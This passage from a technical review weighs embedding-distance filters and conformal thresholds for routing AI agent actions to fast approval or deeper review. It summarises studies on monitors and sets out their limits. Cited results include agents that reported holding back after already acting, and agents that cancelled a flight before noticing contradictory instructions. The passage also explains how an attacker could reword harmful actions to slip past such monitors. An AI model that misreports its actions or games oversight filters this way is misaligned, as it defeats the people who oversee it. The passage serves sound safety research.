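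When the normal data was ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, this rule wrongly accepted 38% of unfamiliar images. A method based on Mahalanobis distance accepted 63% with the same classifier. On a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, the figures were 11% and 17%. One likely reason for the gap is that Mahalanobis distance assumes the embeddings form elliptical clouds, and these embeddings failed a statistical test for that.

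The encoder affected the results about as much as the formula did. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' method accepted 38% of unfamiliar images when the classifier was trained to group images of the same class tightly, and 55% when it was trained in the ordinary way. Leaving out the scaling to length 1 raised the share accepted by 61 percentage points.

The best *k* depended on how densely the stored examples covered the normal data: it was 1,000 with all of ImageNet and 10 with a random 1% of it. The smaller set worked almost as well, wrongly accepting 39% of out-of-distribution images compared with 38% for the full set. It also cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time went on computing the embedding. A company could therefore remove many examples from a large approved set with little loss in detection, provided that it lowers *k* to match.

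Sets of approved agent actions are much less balanced than ImageNet, which has roughly the same number of images in each class. A company may have thousands of stored test runs and only two certificate renewals. With *k* = 10, the filter would escalate every renewal until the set contained ten. A *k* of 3 to 5 seems a better starting point, but it protects against mistakes only if the neighbours are independent. If a program stores a command every time it runs, the three nearest neighbours may be copies of a single bad approval. Counting only approvals of different actions, or by different reviewers, would avoid this.

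Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. In a set of *n* embeddings with *m* numbers each, if the *k*-th neighbour is at distance *r*, the density of normal data around the new input is roughly

*k* / (*c* *n* *r*^(*m* − 1))

where *c* is a constant. A short distance therefore means a high density. They show that a threshold on *r* gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier using these estimates, if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions. That is a reasonable assumption when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs. Harmful agent actions probably don't satisfy it, because many of them resemble routine work.

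### Cases close to the normal data

Detectors do much better on inputs that look nothing like the normal data than on inputs that differ from it only slightly. On four image collections chosen to be hard, the nearest-neighbour rule accepted between 22% and 39% of unfamiliar images as normal, compared with an average of 11% on the usual test collections.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why out-of-distribution inputs are hard to detect when they resemble the training data. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three original classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not rewarded the classifier for distinguishing dogs from cats, so the embeddings of the two animals overlapped.

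Larger models reduce this problem slowly. To find the best result that any distance score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of both normal and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, this classifier made mistakes on a hard collection. Given one image of each kind, it picked the wrong one as unfamiliar more than 5% of the time. Real detectors did worse, partly because most of an embedding is irrelevant to telling the two kinds apart. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the dimensions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

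An embedding of a shell command probably has the same problem, since adding a flag that makes the command destructive may change only a few of the embedding's numbers.

*GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that sets a more general limit. For any detector and any normal data, there is some source of unfamiliar inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. A good score on one collection of unfamiliar inputs therefore can't guarantee a good score on another. The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show how often such inputs occur.

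The best recent evidence on language models comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained safety classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of bad behaviour missing from that set. They then added a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's internal activations, to the classifier's score. They set the thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

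| Kind of failure | Caught by the classifier alone | Caught with Mahalanobis distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
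| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

Adding distance helped in every row, and in another family of models it helped more than a large increase in model size. The best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a classifier with 32 billion. But the combined monitor still caught by far the smallest shares on tool calls and code, which are the closest to agent actions. It missed more than 90% of the hidden tool calls, which included sending private data to outsiders and changing permissions to gain access. The monitor scored whole conversations, so it might do better on single actions. Even so, these results give little reason to expect a distance score alone to catch harmful tool use.

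### A robot that reasons only about unfamiliar scenes

The closest precedent for the complete design, with a fast filter and a slow deeper check, comes from robotics. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP to help drones and self-driving cars deal with hazards that their designers did not foresee, such as a landing pad on fire. A large language model can recognise many such hazards, but it is too slow to examine every camera image from a moving vehicle. AESOP works as follows:

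1. Before deployment, an encoder turns descriptions of scenes in which the robot worked reliably into embeddings, and the system stores them.
2. During operation, an object detector turns each camera image into a short text that lists the visible objects, and the encoder embeds that text.
3. The system compares the new embedding with the stored ones. Its simplest score is the highest cosine similarity, but the main experiments used the five closest matches.
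4. If the scene is too unfamiliar, a larger language model reasons about whether it is dangerous and, if so, chooses a fallback such as landing in a field.
5. Until the answer arrives, the robot moves only in ways that keep its fallbacks within reach.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the stored scenes' own scores, so about one normal scene in 20 triggers the slower model. The system scores each stored scene against the others, because the scene would otherwise be its own closest match.

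The last step was essential. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the fallback the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that started planning only after the model answered succeeded 15%.

Sinha and colleagues tested the filter on simulated driving scenes. The hazards, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, imitated documented failures of self-driving cars.

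| Method | Hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral text embeddings (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet text embeddings (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-4, answering directly from text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning in steps from images | 89% | 10% |
| CLIP image embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP image embeddings, on routes missing from the stored scenes | 99% | 57% |

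Mistral's result is impressive, but the test favoured it in two ways. The text encoders received correct lists of objects, not the output of a real object detector. Every unfamiliar scene was dangerous by design, so the test could not measure how often the filter would react to something new but harmless. The comparison with the GPT models also doesn't show that embeddings would beat a current reasoning model, because those models are now several generations old and judged each scene without the robot's stored experience.

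The last row of the table shows that overlap between stored and test data can make a detector look better than it is. The stored scenes normally included the same routes as the test scenes. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the stored scenes, false alarms from image embeddings rose from 5% to 57%, because ordinary streets that the car had not driven before also looked unfamiliar. Zavrak's random splits of agent sessions inflated scores in a similar way.

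The filter's MPNet embedding took 0.028 seconds on the drone's onboard computer, while a reasoned answer from GPT-4 over the network took 18.88 seconds. But MPNet is the encoder that missed 31% of the driving hazards. A Mistral embedding took 0.32 seconds, still about 59 times faster than GPT-4. Comparing the embeddings added almost nothing to either embedding time.

In three further tests with written scenes, the variety of the stored scenes mattered more than their number. Accuracy rose quickly with the first random samples and then levelled off, but it kept rising steadily as the stored scenes covered more of the normal concepts. Coverage mattered most for an air taxi, where "a flying bird" was normal and "a large swarming flock of birds" was not. Once the stored scenes covered every normal concept, accuracy differed by no more than about five percentage points between scores for most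 encoders. With less coverage, averages over 3, 5 or 10 neighbours did well, while the single nearest neighbour and the Mahalanobis distance usually did poorly. A new approved set will have many gaps, which is another reason to use a few neighbours.

The slower model made mistakes too. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. So even when the filter escalates a hazard, the slower model may not act to prevent it.

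### What later robot monitors found

Later work on robots tested how distance scores behave when a new situation is harmless, which AESOP's driving experiment could not do. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a task, first published in 2024, in which two simulated robots close a box. The robots still succeeded in 41% of runs with box sizes they had not trained on. Three monitors based on embedding distance flagged every one of these runs, so they caught all the failures but also raised a false alarm on every success.

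A monitor of the robots' plans did much better. At each step the robot plans several moves ahead, so consecutive plans overlap. The monitor measures how much the plans differ on the same moves and adds up the differences over time. It caught 99% of failures with the unfamiliar boxes and gave no alarm in 93% of successes. Distance worked well on another task, pushing a block into place, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. The plan monitor caught only 44% of failures in which robots stuck to a consistent plan, so Agia added a model that analyses video of the task. Together they caught 93%.

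In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of signal in a monitor called FIPER. It samples many possible next moves and measures how scattered they are. It raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the moves have also been uncertain. Across five environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and sooner than previous monitors.

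A similar test for a software agent could ask it for its next action several times and escalate if the answers differed, though this would require extra model calls. But FIPER's rule for combining the signals would be risky for fast approval. It raises no alarm if either signal looks normal, so an agent that consistently proposed something completely new would get through. A cautious filter would approve an action only if the action was familiar and the agent was consistent. Even this would not stop an agent that had misunderstood its instructions and proposed the same harmful action every time.

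Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues applied the deep nearest-neighbour method outside robotics, to radar images of vehicles, in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy artificial noise. When they removed the noise, the method marked 66% of the images as outliers for one classifier, yet that classifier correctly identified 98.2% of those outliers, compared with 98.9% of the other images. Distance was more informative on real radar images, where the same classifier correctly identified 52% of outliers and 76% of the rest. So distance sometimes predicts errors, but the number of outliers doesn't show when it does.

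### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

These results support the main objection to using distance as a safety score. Li and colleagues argue that a detector based on embeddings measures whether an input has unusual features, when it should measure whether the input comes from a different source. Even knowing the source would not be enough for a filter for agent actions, because an action from a new source may still be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the Mahalanobis distance monitor flagged 98.4% of them, though it had caught only 8.5% of hidden tool calls. The change of language moved the embeddings much further than the deception did.

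Bayes' rule shows what the distance leaves out. Let *π* be the share of all actions that are harmful, *g*(*z*) the density of safe actions around *z*, and *h*(*z*) the density of harmful ones. The chance that an action at *z* is harmful is

*π* *h*(*z*) / (*π* *h*(*z*) + (1 − *π*) *g*(*z*))

A distance score estimates only *g*. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the example company, and deletions make up 6% of safe actions and 30% of harmful ones. Then about one deletion in 200 is harmful, far above the break-even chance of 1 in 20,000 in the earlier example. But deletions are common, so a new one will usually have many close neighbours and get fast approval. If reading files makes up 40% of safe actions and 1% of harmful ones, only about one read in 40,000 is harmful. Both kinds of action are familiar, but only the reads are safe enough to skip review. By contrast, a harmless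 formatting tool that the company uses once a year would go to a deeper check every time.

The theoretical argument for nearest neighbours also fails here. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly outside the dense regions, which would make *h* low wherever *g* is high, but for deletions both are high.

One response is to estimate *h* as well, by storing harmful examples. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on images by giving a classifier an extra category for everything unfamiliar. It worked when the new images resembled the unfamiliar examples from training. A classifier trained with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to its normal categories of keyboards and porcupines. Stored harmful examples would probably also help only with harmful actions that resemble them.

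Another response is to set a more modest goal for the detector. *GradPCA* treats the practical goal as finding inputs on which a model is likely to fail, whatever their source. This suits a classifier, but an agent can competently carry out a harmful instruction. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that an imperfect distance score can still improve a monitor that also judges harm directly. In their system, though, the score could only add to the grounds for an alarm, so their results don't support using it to skip an examination, as a rule for fast approval would.

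The false alarms are easier to fix than the missed harms. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the examples that define normal, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. A company that gives its agents a new tool might likewise see a burst of needless escalations that ends after a few dozen approvals. But a few dozen careless approvals could also make a dangerous kind of action look normal.

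### From robots to software agents

Much of AESOP's design carries over to software. An agent's program can store embeddings in advance, compare them with little computation, and save slow reasoning for unfamiliar cases. The advice to collect varied examples should hold too. Software is even easier in some ways, because a proposed command is already text, so no object detector can misread it, and most agents can wait for an answer, while a drone has to keep flying safely. But being able to wait also makes speed less valuable. AESOP needed a fast filter because GPT-4 took 19 seconds, whereas Kiro's model review usually takes less than one second.

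AESOP, however, compares scenes, while a filter for agent actions compares the actions themselves. In a familiar scene, the robot's usual controller has a record of working well. The software equivalent of a scene would include the user's request, the state of the files and what the agent has already done, as well as the action. Harmful actions also tend to differ less from safe ones than unusual scenes do from familiar ones. A truck loaded with traffic lights adds an odd object to the description of a road, while a command that deletes files in the wrong folder may differ from a routine one by a single word.

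Finally, the hazards in the robot experiments were accidents that nobody had tried to disguise, and MPNet still missed 31% of the driving hazards. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email can choose the wording of the action that the agent will propose, and can try many versions. A filter's error rate on accidental hazards is therefore at best a lower bound on its error rate against an attacker.

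## Setting the threshold, and what conformal guarantees cover

Using a distance score to route actions requires a threshold that separates fast approval from a deeper check, and the examples so far have assumed 0.10. Conformal calibration instead calculates the threshold from held-out examples. It guarantees a stated error rate on new cases, provided that they are exchangeable with the held-out examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source under the same conditions. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. However, safe examples can bound only the rate of needless escalation, so bounding the rate of false approval requires harmful examples, which are much harder to collect.

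### A threshold from safe examples

Suppose a company sets aside *n* actions that reviewers have judged safe, and keeps them out of the approved set so that they don't match themselves. It computes a distance score for each. When an agent proposes a new action *x*, the program calculates

*p* = (1 + number of held-out safe actions that score at least as high as *x*) / (*n* + 1)

and escalates *x* if *p* is at most *α*, the share of safe actions that the company is willing to escalate. A small *p* means that few safe actions were as unfamiliar as *x*.

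If *x* is safe and exchangeable with the held-out actions, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in a ranking of all the scores. The chance that it is among the *k* highest is therefore *k* / (*n* + 1). This means the chance that *p* is at most *α* is no more than *α*, and ties only make escalation rarer.

With *n* = 199 and *α* = 5%, the program escalates *x* when (1 + count) / 200 is at most 0.05, which happens when no more than nine held-out actions score at least as high as *x*. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest held-out score, and a new safe action has a 5% chance (10 in 200) of scoring above it. For the example company, with 9,990 harmless actions a day, that is about 500 needless escalations daily. AESOP, the robot system, set its threshold in almost the same way.

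The 5% is an average over the sets of 199 examples the company might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. The resulting escalation rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so one company might escalate 350 safe actions a day and another 650. With 1,999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points.

Nothing in the formula refers to harmful actions. If their scores had exactly the same distribution as those of safe actions, the program would approve 95% of them and the guarantee would still hold. Lowering *α* from 5% to 1% raises the threshold, so the program approves more actions of every kind, including harmful ones, even though 1% sounds like a stricter standard.

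If a tool has fewer than 19 held-out safe examples, the program approves every action that uses it, even one unlike any the company has seen. This happens because the smallest possible *p* is 1 / (*n* + 1), which is still above 5% with so few examples. Until a tool has enough examples, the program should escalate every action that uses it.

### A threshold from harmful examples

The mirror image of this rule does bound false approval. The company collects *m* harmful actions, scores each against the approved set, and calculates for a new action

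*q* = (1 + number of harmful examples that score at or below *x*) / (*m* + 1)

The method gives *x* fast approval only if *q* is at most *β*, the largest share of harmful actions it is allowed to approve. If *x* is harmful and exchangeable with the examples, its score is again equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that the score is low enough for approval is at most *β*.

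The smallest possible *q* is 1 / (*m* + 1). For *β* = 1%, this must be at most 0.01, so the company needs at least 99 harmful examples. With fewer, the program approves nothing, so it fails safely. With exactly 99, it approves an action only if the action is closer to the approved set than every harmful example, so a single harmful example close to that set can determine the threshold for all actions. In the earlier example with two approved actions, "delete the billing tests" scored lower than "run the invoice tests". If that deletion were among the 99 examples, the harmless test run would go to a deeper check. With 199 harmful examples, the program can approve an action even if one of them is closer to the approved set, and with 999 it can do so even if nine are closer.

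This bound is also an average, and the variation around it matters more for a safety limit. With 99 examples and the threshold just below the closest one, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the actual false approval rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, the company needs 299 examples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, about 300, for certifying a 1% limit on agents' tool calls.

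A harder problem is that the bound applies only to the kinds of harm in the examples. A bound from 99 destructive shell commands doesn't cover an email that leaks customer data. If the examples mix several kinds of harm, the bound applies only to the overall rate. For example, if payments are 5% of the harmful examples, approving 20% of the harmful payments and no other harmful actions still gives an overall rate of 1%. Separate bounds for five kinds of harm would take at least 495 examples, 99 for each. A company could get these from incidents and from exercises in which its own staff attack the system, but actions that staff invent may not be exchangeable with the ones that agents or attackers will produce.

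The two rules usually give different thresholds. Suppose the safe examples give 0.12 and the harmful ones give 0.03. No threshold then meets both limits. Sending actions between 0.03 and 0.12 to a deeper check breaks the limit on needless escalation, and letting them run breaks the limit on false approval. Only a better score can close the gap. Since a false approval is so much worse than a needless escalation, it seems sensible to take the lower threshold and measure how much review it saves. If it saves almost none, similarity isn't worth using for that tool.

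### Three error rates

People often describe a filter as having "a 1% error rate", which could mean at least three things. The example company's filter, which escalates 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 5% of the others, has these rates:

| Error rate | Calculation | Result | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe actions escalated | 500 / 9,990 | 5% | The rule with safe examples |
| Share of harmful actions approved | 2 / 10 | 20% | The rule with harmful examples |
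| Share of approved actions that are harmful (selective risk) | 2 / 9,492 | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,746 | Neither rule alone |

Selective risk is the one to compare with the break-even chance, which was 1 in 20,000 when the average harm was $10,000. If *a* is the share of safe actions escalated, *b* the share of harmful actions approved and *π* the share of all actions that are harmful, then

selective risk = *πb* / (*πb* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*))

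With *π* = 0.001 and *a* = 5%, reaching 1 in 20,000 requires *b* to be below about 4.7%. If the lower threshold raises *a* to 60%, the program approves far fewer safe actions, so *b* must be below 2%.

The formula also shows why neither conformal rule can guarantee a particular selective risk. If an attack raises the number of harmful actions from 10 to 100 a day while *a* and *b* stay the same, both conformal bounds still hold, but selective risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 471.

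### Conformal abstention in language models

Abstention means declining to decide automatically and passing the case on, or simply answering "I don't know". The term "conformal abstention" comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, who wanted a language model to withhold answers that it was likely to have made up. Their method works as follows:

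1. The model answers a question, then generates ten more answers with some randomness.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the original answer.
3. If the number is below a threshold, the system replies that it doesn't know.

They set the threshold using *n* questions with known answers. They choose the lowest threshold for which (1 + number of wrong answers given) / (*n* + 1) is at most *α*. With 199 questions and *α* = 5%, the model may give at most nine wrong answers over the whole set. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, this method kept errors within the limit. On a dataset with long answers, it also abstained less than a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. They acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

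The rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer. This is easier to bound than selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, because a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers. A stricter threshold can raise or lower selective risk. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. If a stricter threshold removes 50 right answers and one wrong one, 4 of the remaining 49 are wrong, and selective risk rises from 5% to about 8%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that an earlier method for controlling selective risk can fail to find a valid threshold for this reason.

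By 2026 researchers were using conformal methods to decide when a system should act without a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds and give each option a probability. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, averages the models' probabilities and keeps every option above a calibrated cutoff. The system acts if only one option remains and leaves the decision to a person if several do.

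Agreement among the models was a poor reason to act. All three models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 questions. At *α* = 5%, the method kept more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, which sent them to a person. It did the same in 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the models agreed on the right answer. Sending these cases to a person would reduce the share of wrong answers among the remaining unanimous ones from 14.6% to about 4%. Results varied a lot by subject. The method caught 97.5% of the wrong agreements in law, where it sent nearly everything to a person, but only 11.4% in mathematics.

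A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the top option had a probability below 0.95, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of wrong agreements and escalated 26.8% of correct ones. So conformal calibration doesn't make a score better at finding errors. In this system, it adds a guarantee that the options kept include the right answer at least 95% of the time.

That guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as only one option remains, because such a system has several chances to go wrong. If the right answer drops out in 5% of cases at each of four rounds, it could drop out at some point in as many as 20% of cases. An agent that rewords a refused action and tries again creates a similar problem. With *β* = 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at the same harmful goal gets through could be as high as 10%. A program can limit this by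 counting refusals within a session and sending every further attempt to a deeper check.

### Agents that decline to act

In all these systems, a separate rule decides whether to abstain. An agent can also decline on its own, by refusing a task or asking what the user meant. If agents did this reliably, a filter might be less necessary. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably they do it, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

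The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 59.4%. Stronger models have come out since, but better task performance did not reliably bring better judgement about when to stop. On average, models handled 80.6% of the safe tasks correctly and 59.1% of the others. They refused about as often when a task would change something (63% of cases) as when it asked only for information (62%).

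In 115 runs (2.6% of those that called for restraint), the agent reported holding back when it had already taken the action or delivered what it should have withheld. Seven models cancelled a flight before identifying a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it. A filter has to stop an action like this before it runs, and it can't treat an agent's decision to proceed as evidence that the action is safe. But a distance score might also miss the problem, because cancelling a flight is familiar behaviour for a travel-booking agent and the problem lies in the instructions.

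### Conformal limits on tool calls

A few recent systems apply conformal thresholds directly to agent actions. In *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), the agent operates a phone by tapping and typing. A trained model estimates the risk of each proposed step from the screen, the user's goal and the step itself. Steps with estimated risk below a conformal threshold run immediately. The rest go to a slower model that can stop the agent, make it reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

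CORA's threshold limits harmful steps that run as a share of all steps the agent proposes. The paper describes a 1% setting as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the harmful share of actions that run, called selective risk, can be much higher. If the system runs only 500 of 10,000 proposed steps, the 1% limit allows 100 of those 500 to be harmful, or 20%. In the example company, only 0.1% of actions are harmful, so even a program that approved everything would meet the 1% limit. A useful limit would have to be far below 0.1%. To set a limit of 1 in 20,000, the company would need at least 19,999 labelled actions, of which only about 20 would be harmful.

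On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA responded correctly to 79.8%, compared with 44.4% for the AutoGLM-VLM agent without it. However, the share of harmful steps was slightly higher with CORA (4.4% compared with 3.6%), and it intervened unnecessarily in 19.2% of cases. On a matched set of harmless tasks, the rate of unnecessary interventions was 0.4%. On another benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 54% of safe ones, so its performance on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its performance on another.

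Rahman and colleagues come closest to a similarity filter. They score each argument of a tool call by how much it resembles text from untrusted sources, such as web pages and emails, minus how much it resembles the user's request. A recipient address that appears only in an email gets a high score. They set a separate conformal threshold for each role an argument can play, such as "target", which determines where an action goes, or "content", which is ordinary text like the body of an email.

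They separate the roles because an overall limit on the error rate can hide failures in a rare but important role. If a role makes up a share *r* of all arguments, an overall limit of *α* allows an error rate of up to *α* / *r* within that role. Targets were about 12% of arguments, so a 1% overall limit could allow errors on about 8% of targets. On one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every target that an attacker had altered.

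The table shows the results on recorded sessions from six models. Task success is calculated as if the program rejects any call with a flagged argument.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| A separate limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

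Separate limits stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. Replacing a suspicious value with one from a trusted source, where one existed, raised task success to 25.2%. Nobody reran the agents after an intervention, so the actual loss of useful work could be larger or smaller.

Rahman and colleagues had between 0 and 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for calibration, depending on the model and how they divided the data. The average lowest limit they could certify ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models. They had to group credentials with targets and commands, which gives a guarantee for the group but only a weak one for credentials. A company that wants a separate threshold for each tool will face the same shortage of examples, especially for dangerous tools that its agents seldom use.

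### Where exchangeability fails

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and a deployed agent can break it in several ways.

New tools are the easiest case to notice. Needless escalations rise well above *α*, as they did on the unfamiliar streets in the robot experiments, and stay there until the company adds fresh examples.

The effects of a model update are harder to detect. The new version may write commands in a different style, which would also increase escalations. But it may make different mistakes too, and if these are closer to the approved set than the old ones were, false approvals will rise unnoticed. Rahman and colleagues show that if a threshold keeps an error rate below *α* under the old conditions, the rate under the new ones is at most *α* plus the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between the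 old and new conditions. With a distance of 0.10, a 1% bound becomes 11%. A company can't measure the distance for harmful actions that its new model hasn't yet proposed.

In practice, a threshold can still hold after such changes. When Rahman and colleagues changed the model or the attack without adjusting their thresholds, the separate thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% target in all eight conditions. They also held in all 24 tests on sets of tools missing from the calibration data, while a single threshold for the whole call held in 12. These results are encouraging, but they come from two benchmarks and are not a guarantee.

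Linked steps create another difficulty, because actions from the same session resemble each other. If 199 held-out actions come from five sessions, they contain much less information than 199 unrelated ones, and the true error rate could be far from 5%. One remedy is to keep a single randomly chosen action from each session. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, instead treat the entire run as one example. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, so long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are risk scores between 0 and 1 for the steps, the score for the run is

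*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₖ)

Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.40, so a series of slightly unusual steps can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. This partly addresses harm that builds up over several steps, but a run still scores zero if every step does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise reports that a correct prediction about one action does not guarantee a safe run. Calibrating on whole runs also leaves fewer examples, since 10,000 actions in sessions of 50 provide only 200.

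When conditions drift, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. They also calculate an effective sample size from the weights *w*ᵢ:

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

If 20 of 1,000 past runs share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 20. An unweighted rule with 20 examples couldn't certify any limit below 1/21, or 4.8%, so a low effective size is a useful warning that the threshold is based on little evidence.

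An attacker who adapts deliberately breaks exchangeability. If each version of a harmful action has a 1% chance of approval, an attacker who writes 20 versions and submits the one closest to the approved set may have a chance of up to 20%. Rahman and colleagues tested a related change, in which the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent had read. With the limit set at 2%, a threshold calibrated on the original attacks let through 4.8% of altered targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate below 0.1%, but the program had to block or change between 77% and 84% of harmless arguments to achieve this.

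At the 84% end of that range, the score had an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than random guessing. The conformal bound still held, because the program could meet it by blocking nearly everything. A valid conformal bound therefore doesn't show that a score can detect harm, and a company that reports one also needs to report how many safe actions the filter still approves.

### Calibrating for changed conditions

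A designer who can foresee how conditions will change can add examples of those changes to the calibration set. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried this with robots that follow written instructions. Their monitor estimates the risk that the robot will fail from its internal activations. The conformal threshold comes from successful runs, so, like the rule that uses safe examples, it controls false alarms but not missed failures. A threshold set under the original conditions becomes unreliable when the lighting, objects or wording of the instructions change.

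SAFECAST deliberately makes such changes by adding distracting objects to a scene or rewording an instruction. It then runs the robot again and uses the new runs both to train the monitor and to set the threshold. The results below are F1 scores averaged over nine settings of *α*. The first two rows come from simulation and the last two from a physical robot.

| Robot controller | Flag every run | Original monitor | New runs in calibration only | New runs in training and calibration |
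|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, physical | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, physical | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The additional runs helped every time, but recalibration alone made little difference. For π₀ on the physical robot, even the full method had a lower F1 score than a rule that flags every run. More than half of those runs failed, so flagging everything does well on F1, but the monitor's low score still means it missed many failures or raised many false alarms. The calibration sets were also small. The original set for this robot had 14 successful runs, too few to support any *α* below 6.7%.

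Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail when a change is unlike those in their examples. For software agents, the equivalent would be to add, before the next version of the model goes into use, safe actions with renamed folders, reworded messages and commands from that version. This should reduce the burst of needless escalations after an update. To protect against false approvals, the company would also need harmful actions from the new model, and could get some by running it on test tasks in a sandbox.

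### Adjusting the threshold during use

A system can also keep changing its threshold as results come in, which removes the need for exchangeability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one such method, conformal decision theory, which controls the average risk over a long period without assumptions about where the cases come from. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, developed another for language models that answer questions. It is of particular interest because it controls selective risk, and because it allows for an opponent who chooses each question after seeing how the system handled the earlier ones. For each question:

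1. The system picks one of 1,000 candidate thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well.
2. It gives the model's answer if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
3. If it gave an answer, the user marks the answer right or wrong.
4. The system updates every threshold that would have led to the same decision, since the user's mark applies equally to all of them.

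In one simulation, a language model asked questions about a series of passages and GPT-5.4 answered them. After 15,000 questions, selective risk had fallen to about 11%, against a target of 10%, compared with 19% when the system answered everything. Another test with the same target mixed easy and hard questions. When 80% of the questions were hard, selective risk for GPT-5.4 reached 13.8%. The system's error rate on the hard questions stayed at roughly 16% to 21% whatever the mixture, so a good overall figure partly reflected the share of easy questions. Similarly, thousands of harmless test runs could hide a poor record on payments.

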